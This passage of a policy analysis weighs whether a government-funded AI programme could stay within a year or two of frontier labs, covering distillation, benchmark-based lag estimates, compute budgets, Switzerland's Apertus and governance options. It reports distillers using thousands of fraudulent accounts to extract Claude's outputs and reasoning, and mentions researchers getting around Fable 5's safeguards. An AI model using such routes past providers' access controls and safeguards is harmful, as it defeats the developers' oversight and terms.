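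Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. In August 2026 he wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is probably most useful for getting a model started in a new field where the leaders are far ahead. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of the main fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to get good results using the newest models as teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works better. This is encouraging for a public programme, which may not need access to frontier models at all.

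### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

A lab with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute could try to keep up by inventing better methods than theirs, reproducing their methods, or using their models to improve its own. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that all this might narrow the gap several-fold but probably wouldn't close it.

It gives a follower little chance of outinventing the leaders. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and they had enough compute to test ideas at a scale that gave meaningful results. DeepSeek has made clever improvements, but the richer labs read its papers and can use them too.

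Reproducing the leaders' methods has the same drawback, and it also takes time. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leaders moved on. Followers also still need to run experiments, as MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's spending shows. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2–3% when others working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%, which is a real benefit but far less than a factor of ten.

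Epoch AI is more hopeful about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, because the leaders gain little from weaker models' answers. But it acknowledges that the evidence for a several-fold saving is patchy, and that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

This should discourage a company that has to win customers from OpenAI, but it is rather good news for a public programme. By the lag formula, with f at 2.4 and d at 3, a programme with a tenth of the leaders' effective compute is about 14 months behind. If copying makes its compute go three times as far, the lag falls to about seven months. Epoch AI counts that as failing to keep up, but a government that planned for a one-year lag would be ahead of schedule.

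The delays also matter less when the lag is longer. A follower that takes seven months to work out a new method and three months to train with it needs ten months in total, so it can stay within a one-year lag but not a six-month one.

The programme can't subtract all of this from its budget, though, because recent estimates of the catch-up rate already include some of the benefit of copying. Many of the models behind those estimates came from developers who were reading the leaders' papers, and some of those developers were probably distilling the leaders' models. Applying a further threefold saving to a d of 3 or 5 would therefore count part of the benefit twice. A longer lag gives the programme more time to find out what worked for others, but it still needs experiments to make those methods work with its own data and chips.

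### How much of this is still open

The frontier labs publish much less than they did in the days of GPT-2, and they are more careful about what their models reveal. Google at first showed users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, and researchers built on it, but Google soon hid it, probably to prevent distillation. Most Chinese labs still publish their weights and code, so engineers in other countries can learn more about building a large model from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

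Distillation has become a cause of diplomatic dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

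Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150–400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and Toner also thinks it is probably not the main factor. CNAS counters that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to go to such trouble for nothing. But the tokens are so cheap that distillation could be worthwhile even if the gain is modest. Settling the question would require training the same large model with and without the distilled data, and CNAS estimates that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

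The United States has so far responded mostly with warnings and technical defences. A White House memorandum in April 2026 accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A bill to identify and punish them passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously that month, but in mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to enact it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of October, the government hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique.

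Anthropic has gone further on its own by tightening its checks on the educational and research accounts that distillers had exploited. In October it also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning. Toner warns that such defences will probably also affect legitimate users.

A government can't open thousands of fake accounts, so whether it can train on a lab's outputs depends on the lab's terms of use. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. A national model that replaced paid subscriptions in schools and ministries would look a lot like a competitor. A government that is also a large customer could try to negotiate permission when it buys access, preferably before it announces its own model.

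Otherwise, a follower can use an open-weight model as the teacher. The American company Thinking Machines did this with its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The company did its own pre-training, then used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin post-training. If Anthropic's accusations are right, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from Claude.

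## How far behind the followers are now

On 3 December 2026, the best model anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, as Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Both lags are much shorter than the year or two that a public programme might plan for. Other measurements put the lag at up to ten months, and the estimates differ mostly because they use different tests.

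### How test scores become months

Raschka uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counts the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no open-weight model had beaten it in the meantime. A follower's lag drops with each release and then grows daily until the next, so measuring it on release day gives the lowest figure.

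From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. This standard is generous, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it won in at least 5% of them. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, the average lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the index's usual rise of about 14 points a year.

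The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then rescales them so that 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, at 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

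### One model, five lags

By DeepSeek's own published scores, V4 Pro was only two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks open-weight models on another Artificial Analysis index, gives almost the same figure. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives two longer lags:

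| Source | Tests | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Tests it chose itself | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated attack on a company network | Weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
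| CAISI | Nine tests in five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

CAISI's figure is so much higher than DeepSeek's partly because developers couldn't easily prepare for two of CAISI's nine tests. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language, and CAISI has never published the tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on it, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On GPQA Diamond, the public science exam, the three models scored 90%, 91% and 96%. All three also scored above 90% on every mathematics test, and tests that easy can't show much of a gap.

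CAISI has an interest in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of the effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. AISI also found a longer lag on the simulated attack, which makes it harder to attribute CAISI's eight-month estimate to national bias.

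The same pattern appears across many models. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can write practice tasks that closely resemble a public test, and followers seem to do this more than the frontier labs. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) placed its GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but on PortBench it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

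### Long tasks and unreleased models

Until July 2026, American officials took comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on Artificial Analysis's main index and, by Moonshot's own figures, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

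A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

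Models can therefore be close on short questions and far apart on long jobs, where one bad decision can spoil everything after it. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short cyber tasks but almost seven months behind on its simulated attacks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

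However, the lag isn't always longer on long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a person would need. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't search for their best settings.

All of these lags are between models that outsiders can test, and frontier labs often have better ones that they haven't released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic took at most about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. Followers also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the two delays should be added to the lag, but that could be a couple of months. Public models are the right comparison for a government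 that wants to know what its citizens could otherwise buy, but not for one worried about a rival's cyber capabilities.

The best followers' general-purpose models appear to be about three to six months behind the frontier on public tests and six to ten months behind on unfamiliar or demanding ones.

### Whether budgets explain the lags

The evidence fits the lag formula's prediction that a follower with a constant share of the leaders' effective compute stays a constant time behind. Epoch AI guesses that the gap in total compute between Chinese and American developers hasn't changed much, and that this is why the gap in capability hasn't either. The lag it measured averaged three months from 2023 to October 2025 and was four months in early 2026. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In December, AISI's follow-up on Kimi K3.1 Pro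 (2026) found that the gap had broadly held.

The formula predicts the length of the lag less well. OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about 23 times as much as Zhipu AI's did in a year, so with f at 2.4 and d at 3, the formula puts Zhipu AI about 19 months behind. Its measured lag is three to seven months.

A faster catch-up rate would explain part of the difference. At a d of 10, the predicted lag falls to a year. If copying makes Zhipu AI's compute three times as effective, the lag falls to about eight months, though a d of 10 probably already includes some of that benefit. Zhipu AI can also raise money for chips much more easily than before. Its revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion in the six months after it listed in January 2026.

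Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, is much more speculative. If CAISI is right that the two models are about equally capable, DeepSeek matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to match a given capability falls 15- to 18-fold a year, close to the median of 16-fold that Scher found for catch-up in general.

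The formula fits countries better than it fits companies. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). With the same f and d, the formula gives a lag of one year for this sevenfold gap, and CAISI finds that China's best models tend to be about eight months behind. The match may be partly luck, since each country divides its chips among many companies and uses.

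The formula does worst with rich followers:

| Follower and model | Measured lag at release | Known resources |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2 months; about 5 on cyber | An earlier model, Kimi K2.5, took about 1/11 of GPT-5's training compute |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro (2026) | 2–8 months | About 1/7 of GPT-5's training compute |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-5.2 (2026) | 3–7 months | $216 million of R&D compute in an earlier year |
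| Amazon, Ergo (2026) | 6 months | One of the world's largest cloud businesses |
| Meta, Muse Spark (2026) | 2 months | Far more money than any of the Chinese companies here |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Roughly none | About 8 times GPT-5's training compute |

Amazon's model, Ergo, is three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3, even though Amazon could outspend Moonshot many times over. Amazon may have chosen to spend less on Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

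### Meta and xAI

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it was only 71 days behind the best closed models by Raschka's measure. But Cloutier and colleagues write that its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, ended the momentum that DeepSeek's R1 had given open-weight models. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and went on an expensive hiring spree.

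In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model that scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, just below the 155.3 that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. Meta's money didn't prevent the failure of Llama 4, but it probably helped the company recover within about a year. A public programme that spent its whole budget on a similarly disappointing model might not get a second chance.

xAI did reach the frontier. Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, marginally above OpenAI's o3, after a training run that Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A month later, GPT-5 scored 150.0 with perhaps an eighth of that compute, although other estimates put the ratio at a fifth. By January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had also passed Grok 4, with about a ninetieth of the compute. These scores have wide margins of error, and the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but a difference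 that large is hard to explain away. Epoch AI thinks that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

xAI seems to have bought its place at the frontier with computing power instead of better methods, and it couldn't stay there on those terms. It now rents one of its clusters to Anthropic, so a lack of chips was probably not what held it back. For a government, this is a warning against a plan that consists mainly of a very large data centre.

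### What carries over to a public programme

Zhipu AI's accounts provide a check on the budget for a programme one year behind. A frontier training run cost about $490 million in mid-2025, so by the same rules as before, such a programme would then have needed about $410 million a year for its final run and other R&D compute. Zhipu AI spent about half that and is less than a year behind even on CAISI's tests. The compute budget therefore looks sufficient, and perhaps generous, for a team as good as Zhipu AI's.

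A new public team probably won't be as good as followers like Zhipu AI, which has existed since 2019 and has been releasing language models since 2021. Anthropic also says some Chinese companies distilled Claude without permission, which a government couldn't do.

The published lags also measure only the best follower at each point in time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open-weight models, of which only 23 beat every earlier open-weight model. A government that funds one laboratory should expect a model more like the other 301, unless it has reason to think its laboratory is exceptional.

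Even a programme that stayed only one year behind the frontier labs would produce a weaker model than the best free ones, which are less than a year behind on every measurement here. It would spend about $2.9 billion a year for control over how its model was trained, and for protection in case Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI stop publishing their models.

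## What publicly funded programmes have built, and what held them back

Governments have announced many AI projects since 2023, but few have trained a large model. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Infrastructure such as data centres made up 80% of those that began in the first half of 2026.

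Most national models are adaptations of foreign open-weight models, usually American ones and most often Meta's Llama. About 40% of the model projects train from scratch, the highest share so far. Roughly two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, whereas Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. CNAS describes them all as far behind the frontier but doesn't estimate the lag in months.

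A large AI budget doesn't necessarily produce a large model. Saudi Arabia's state company HUMAIN has more than $100 billion in planned investment, mostly for data centres, but it built its Arabic models on Llama 2, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight models, Falcon, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it still depends on American chips and had to accept American export conditions to get them.

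### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is the best-documented model that a government has paid to train from scratch. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 of the Alps supercomputer's 10,752 Nvidia chips.

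That run took 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS contributed over 10 million chip-hours in total, some of them for research on more specialised models, and the universities' governing board added money. The core team had 17 members, and about 70 others contributed.

Apertus is good at translation and multilingual conversation, but weak at programming, mathematics and reasoning. In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy estimates that Apertus was already about two years behind the best American models when it launched in September 2025. Artificialy is a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, so it has little reason to understate the model's abilities. Heise's *Apertus tested* also concluded that Apertus couldn't compete with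 the best models of the time.

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026, after training the large model on another 2 trillion tokens. The new version can interpret images, and it reasons better and follows instructions more reliably. Even if it matched the frontier of July 2024, keeping the lag at two years, it would be nearly two and a half years behind by December 2026. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

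People have downloaded Apertus over four million times, but its community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments and just over a hundred models derived from it. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles confidential papers in several languages. CNAS reports that Ticino's adapted version translates such documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

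The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus in a chatbot that answers residents' questions about the city, and found that too many statements in its answers had no support in the official sources. The public version of the chatbot runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its OpenAI family, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5*.

### Other programmes

The European Union has spread its efforts over many institutions and smaller models. Spain's Salamandra and Germany's Teuken have versions with 7 billion parameters, and the largest EuroLLM model has 22 billion. Given their size, these models are probably further behind the frontier than Apertus is. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) write that such institutions have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers but still produce models that hardly anyone uses.

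Europe's next step is to build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 in its Colossus 2 cluster, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. Even so, one gigafactory would have 24 times as many chips as the Apertus team used. Whether it produces a competitive model depends on whether one team can use most of those chips for months at a time.

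In August 2025 the South Korean government pledged about $390 million to five company-led teams competing to train models from scratch, and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews. If the teams shared the money equally, each would get under $80 million, about a third of what Zhipu AI spent on R&D compute in a year. CNAS lists South Korea among the few places with working programmes for all three of computing, models and data, but it also judges sovereign models to be far behind, presumably including the Korean ones.

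India has 11 projects, more than any other country in the CNAS survey. In February 2026 it presented two models, Sarvam and Param2, at an international summit in Delhi. Woodward and Rogoyski say India is aiming for models for Indian languages, health care and education, and isn't trying to match frontier models.

The United States has supported open models but has not built a national one. In 2025 the National Science Foundation pledged $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit developer of Olmo, and Nvidia added $77 million. When Olmo 3.1 came out late that year, it scored well below DeepSeek-R1's January result on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. That put it about a year or more behind the frontier on such questions.

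### What slows public programmes down

A public AI programme would depend on an annual budget vote to cover the daily costs of its data centres. Lockwood asks what would happen to a public AI cluster when the US Congress fails to pass a budget. When that happened during his time in government computing, he kept his salary only because he worked for a contractor. A programme renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay almost $5 million for every day they sat idle. Lockwood adds that budget swings of around 8% at American science agencies drive away staff and industrial partners.

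Procurement causes a different delay. A government usually buys a supercomputer in one large order and keeps it for several years, while the labs buy or rent new chips all the time. If computing per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, new chips offer 7.6 times as much computing per dollar as a machine bought five years earlier. Politicians may also choose a site for the jobs it brings to a region, even if another site has cheaper power and better cooling.

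Most public supercomputers serve scientists, who share the machine and wait in a queue to run fairly short jobs. Training a large model requires thousands of chips working together for months. CSCS had to reserve part of Alps for Apertus and raise the time limit for each job to 48 hours. The team set up each job to queue the next one automatically. Some component failed every few hours, so the software saved the model every 250 training steps to limit the lost work.

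Slow file storage, a faulty driver and operating system crashes made the early runs erratic. After engineers fixed these problems, the system reached 80% of the ideal speed-up on 4,096 chips. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think they could now do the whole run in about 90 days. The next Swiss model should be quicker to train if the same people are still there.

Public bodies also take fewer legal risks with data. The Apertus team removed pages from websites whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even when the pages came from copies others had made years earlier. It also left out post-training data without a permissive licence. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which used Apertus for one of its own models, says that such openness reduces performance somewhat. He still chose Apertus partly for that openness, because his researchers needed to know exactly what data had gone into the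 model.

Pay scales make it hard to hire and keep experienced people. Lockwood notes that an American agency would have to pay leading researchers more than the president earns. He also thinks slow organisations that can't easily dismiss poor performers demoralise the ambitious people who work there. He advises accepting constant turnover, as programmes for young researchers already do, and offering joint appointments and sabbaticals.

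Governments divide their limited money among many projects. Tan and colleagues give $30 million as an example of what a country might spend on a new public model, which is far too little to compete with the frontier labs. Ten equal programmes that pooled their compute would reduce their lag by about 14 months, according to the lag formula with f = 2.4 and d = 3. But each country would have to give up control of its own project, and countries often start these projects to have that control.

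Public developers also learn little from their users. A company with a popular chatbot can see where people rephrase a question or give up, and use this in further training. In July 2025 ChatGPT had about 80% of the world's consumer chatbot market. The Apertus team publishes its model's weights, so other organisations run the model and the team doesn't see most of the conversations. In September 2026 the team arranged to receive feedback that users choose to share from Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

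### Can a government do this at all?

Lockwood doubts that better management would fix these problems. He thinks governments innovate well where there is no commercial market, as with nuclear weapons and the Moon landings. AI is profitable, so private firms will always face more demanding customers and move faster. A scientific supercomputer that arrives a year late keeps a few researchers waiting, but the same delay can lose an AI company a fortune. He would leave large language models to industry and have governments concentrate on scientific computing, safety and AI for science.

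Lockwood also considers government supercomputers too unreliable for serious training. In 2024 he wrote that he would love to see one of the ten most powerful train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper. Apertus partly meets this challenge, because its training run of 15 trillion tokens was completed on Alps, which was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers. The model was far smaller than he had in mind, but the run shows that a public centre can keep thousands of chips working on one model for months.

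*Against Comparative Advantage* counters this kind of pessimism with the example of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that the country had no comparative advantage in steel because it lacked iron ore, capital and skilled workers. The government backed a new company, POSCO, anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the most efficient steel producer in the world, and in 1985 POSCO's costs were two-thirds lower than those of US Steel.

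POSCO shows that a state can create an industry that experts have dismissed. But a steelworks can stay competitive for decades, while an AI model is out of date within a year or two. South Korea had time to learn from its mistakes before its first plant became obsolete, whereas a public AI programme has to start its next model before it knows how well the last one has done.

Lockwood's argument about speed is strongest against a government that wants to lead. A programme that plans to stay two years behind doesn't need to release its models first, but it still has to improve every year, and it will struggle to do that if it loses its best engineers after each model.

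### How much comes from small budgets

Apertus allows a rough estimate of how much of the lag came from its budget and how much from its institutions. Its final training run cost about $12 million, compared with about $490 million for Grok 4, which came out two months earlier. With f at 2.4 and d at 3, the lag formula predicts a lag of about 23 months from that difference in cost. This is almost exactly Magnolfi's estimate, so on this evidence the small budget explains the entire lag.

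DeepSeek's record suggests that the size of the final training run does not explain Apertus's two-year lag. DeepSeek-R1 took less compute to train than Apertus and came out eight months earlier, but it was only about four months behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. R1 took roughly a tenth of o1's training compute, and Apertus took roughly a tenth of GPT-5's. Both ratios rely on speculative estimates for the OpenAI models, but the size of the final run would not account for such a large difference in lag.

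The Swiss did much less research around that run. Of the 10 million or so chip-hours from CSCS, about 6 million went on the final run of the large model. For every dollar spent on that run, this leaves roughly 70 cents for everything else, including the smaller model and the specialised ones, compared with three to seven dollars at MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The Apertus team also released its model without the kind of reinforcement learning that made R1 good at reasoning. It listed that training as future work, although DeepSeek had published its method months before.

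Full openness can't be the main reason Apertus lags, because Olmo 3 is just as open. Olmo 3 came much closer to the best open-weight models of its size, with less than a quarter of Apertus's chip-hours. But some of the lag reflects different priorities. About 40% of Apertus's training text is in languages other than English, which helps a migration office in Ticino but does little for programming scores.

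If a team as good as DeepSeek's could have trained a model about six months behind the frontier with a run of this size, the cost of the final run explains about a quarter of Apertus's lag. The rest comes from too few experiments, less experience, legal limits and the choice of goals. More money would have paid for more experiments, so not all of that remainder is the institutions' fault.

Money matters more for smaller programmes, and more each year as frontier runs become more expensive. Suppose a government spends $30 million at the end of 2026 and, like the private followers, puts about $5 million of it into the final run. The formula gives a lag of almost three years behind a $1.5 billion frontier run. A public team that beat the formula by about 12 to 16 months, as Zhipu AI does, would still be more than a year and a half behind. With a budget that small, a lack of money causes over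 half of the lag, and better institutions might shorten the lag by about a year.

### A company, a treaty or a contract

Tan and colleagues want middle powers to set up a joint company modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. The company would pool computing, do the expensive pre-training and sell one product. Each country would contribute an existing lab or company, adapt the shared model to its own language and laws, and run it in its own data centres. Managers would make commercial decisions without fixed national quotas, and the governments would agree in advance how to close the company if it failed.

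Tan and colleagues would start small, with ten people, three months and about $150,000 worth of computing. The first product would use existing open models, because they think the company should find users before it spends $2 billion on a frontier model. This plan directly addresses the lack of product feedback and the number of small projects that held back public programmes. A company can also pay more than a ministry and avoid some of the ministry's rules.

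Airbus is good evidence that governments can pool rival national industries and compete with a dominant American firm. In the late 1960s Europe had several aircraft makers, each too small to compete with Boeing. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, financed a shared company and promised it orders, and its first airliner, the A300, established itself in the market. But governments had a lot of influence over the national airlines that bought the aircraft, and they have much less over the millions of people choosing a chatbot. Airbus also had the advantage that an aircraft design sells for decades. Other politically sponsored projects have failed, such as Gaia-X, a European cloud project that suffered from infighting.

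Hoos and Irgens, who chair a European network of AI research labs, prefer a treaty organisation modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that 12 countries founded in 1954. A treaty commits its members to pay for many years and protects the laboratory from any one government or company. Each member appoints a scientist and a political delegate to the governing body. Researchers come to a single site and later take what they learned home. Hoos and Irgens complain that the European Commission compares its gigafactories to CERN although the gigafactories have none of this structure.

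CERN has kept its funding and focus for seventy years, which is good evidence that a treaty can protect a programme from the uncertainty of annual budgets. It is weaker evidence that a treaty laboratory could keep pace with private labs, because CERN doesn't need customers and has no commercial rival that could make its discoveries obsolete. A treaty also doesn't guarantee steady support. The fusion project ITER has one, and Tan and colleagues blame its delays on wavering political and financial commitments. A treaty laboratory would be better suited to long-term research on safety or new methods than to releasing a competitive model every year.

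A government can also pay a private lab to do the work. Lockwood points out that American science agencies have long worked this way, with contractors running national laboratories such as Oak Ridge and computer companies building the machines. The staff don't have to accept civil service pay, and the government doesn't have to copy an industry that already exists.

This arrangement has many precedents. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* examines 35 past American innovations, from the computer to the atomic bomb. The government led 78% of the megaprojects and 57% of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, most often through a consortium or a private contract. It led only 23% of the AI developments. The list includes only technologies that somebody developed, so it can't show how often government projects fail.

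In the same study, 11 forecasters and policy experts estimated who would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming it appears in the United States by 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance to a project under government control. They thought a consortium of labs (14%) or a single contractor (9%) was more likely than a government laboratory (4%).

Other governments have fewer labs to choose from, and a lab they support may be sold to a foreign company. In 2024 the American chip company AMD bought Finland's Silo AI, which had trained models on publicly funded supercomputers, for about $665 million. In 2026 Canada's Cohere acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha. A contract can give the government its own copy of the weights and training code, and the right to keep using both after a sale, but the engineers who know how to build the next model are free to leave.

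## What a model that lags is good for

The migration office in Ticino gets good use out of Apertus, a model about two years behind the frontier, for translating documents. The same model would be a poor choice for defending a power grid against hackers who have a much newer one. Before a government decides to lag, it needs to know which of its uses an older model would serve well and which involve opponents who may have newer models.

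### Where a lag costs little

The quality of the model seldom holds back work in public services. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that more than a decade later, doctors spend about half their day completing those records and a quarter of it with patients, because hospitals hadn't worked out how to use the technology well. The same may happen with AI, and governments are starting late. American federal agencies trail private companies in adopting it, according to Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025). If an agency hasn't found a use for last year's model, it loses nothing by not having the latest one.

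The model still has to be good enough for the task, and Apertus wasn't good enough for Zurich's public chatbot. Leicht expects the standard to rise as the public gets better AI. If companies use frontier models to write regulatory filings and legal challenges, officials with a weaker model may not keep up.

A lagging model is probably good enough for much scientific work too, though the evidence is thinner. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lags, nearly matched GPT-5.5 on science questions but did far worse at rewriting programs. A biologist who wants help choosing a statistical test would hardly notice the lag, but a group that wants its simulation code rebuilt would. Researchers who have stored a model's weights can also repeat an experiment years later with the same model, whereas a company can withdraw a commercial model at any time.

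For small languages, the training text matters most. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier* (2024) warns that small language communities in the EU already have too little of it, and that strict enforcement of privacy rules could make the shortage worse. A government could contribute parliamentary records or broadcasting archives that foreign labs have never collected. It is uncertain whether a lagging model trained on this text would beat a newer one. Ticino's version of Apertus beat Llama Scout at translation, but Llama Scout was itself well behind the frontier, and Italian isn't a small language.

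Buyers with confidential data may be unable to use the best model. Anthropic keeps data from customers of its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy hurts it with customers. A court or hospital that can't send its records abroad has to choose among models it can run itself. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), buyers for power grids, water systems, railways and ports may also care more about who operates a system, and under which country's law, than about the quality of the model.

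### Where a lag costs a lot

A cyber defender's model has to keep up with the attacker's. Criminals can download open-weight models that are roughly four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, so a public model a year behind would be weaker than the ones they can use.

Routine security work is less demanding. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models, including the downloadable Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. A publicly funded model could therefore check a ministry's software for ordinary mistakes, but a well-equipped attacker would probably find flaws it missed.

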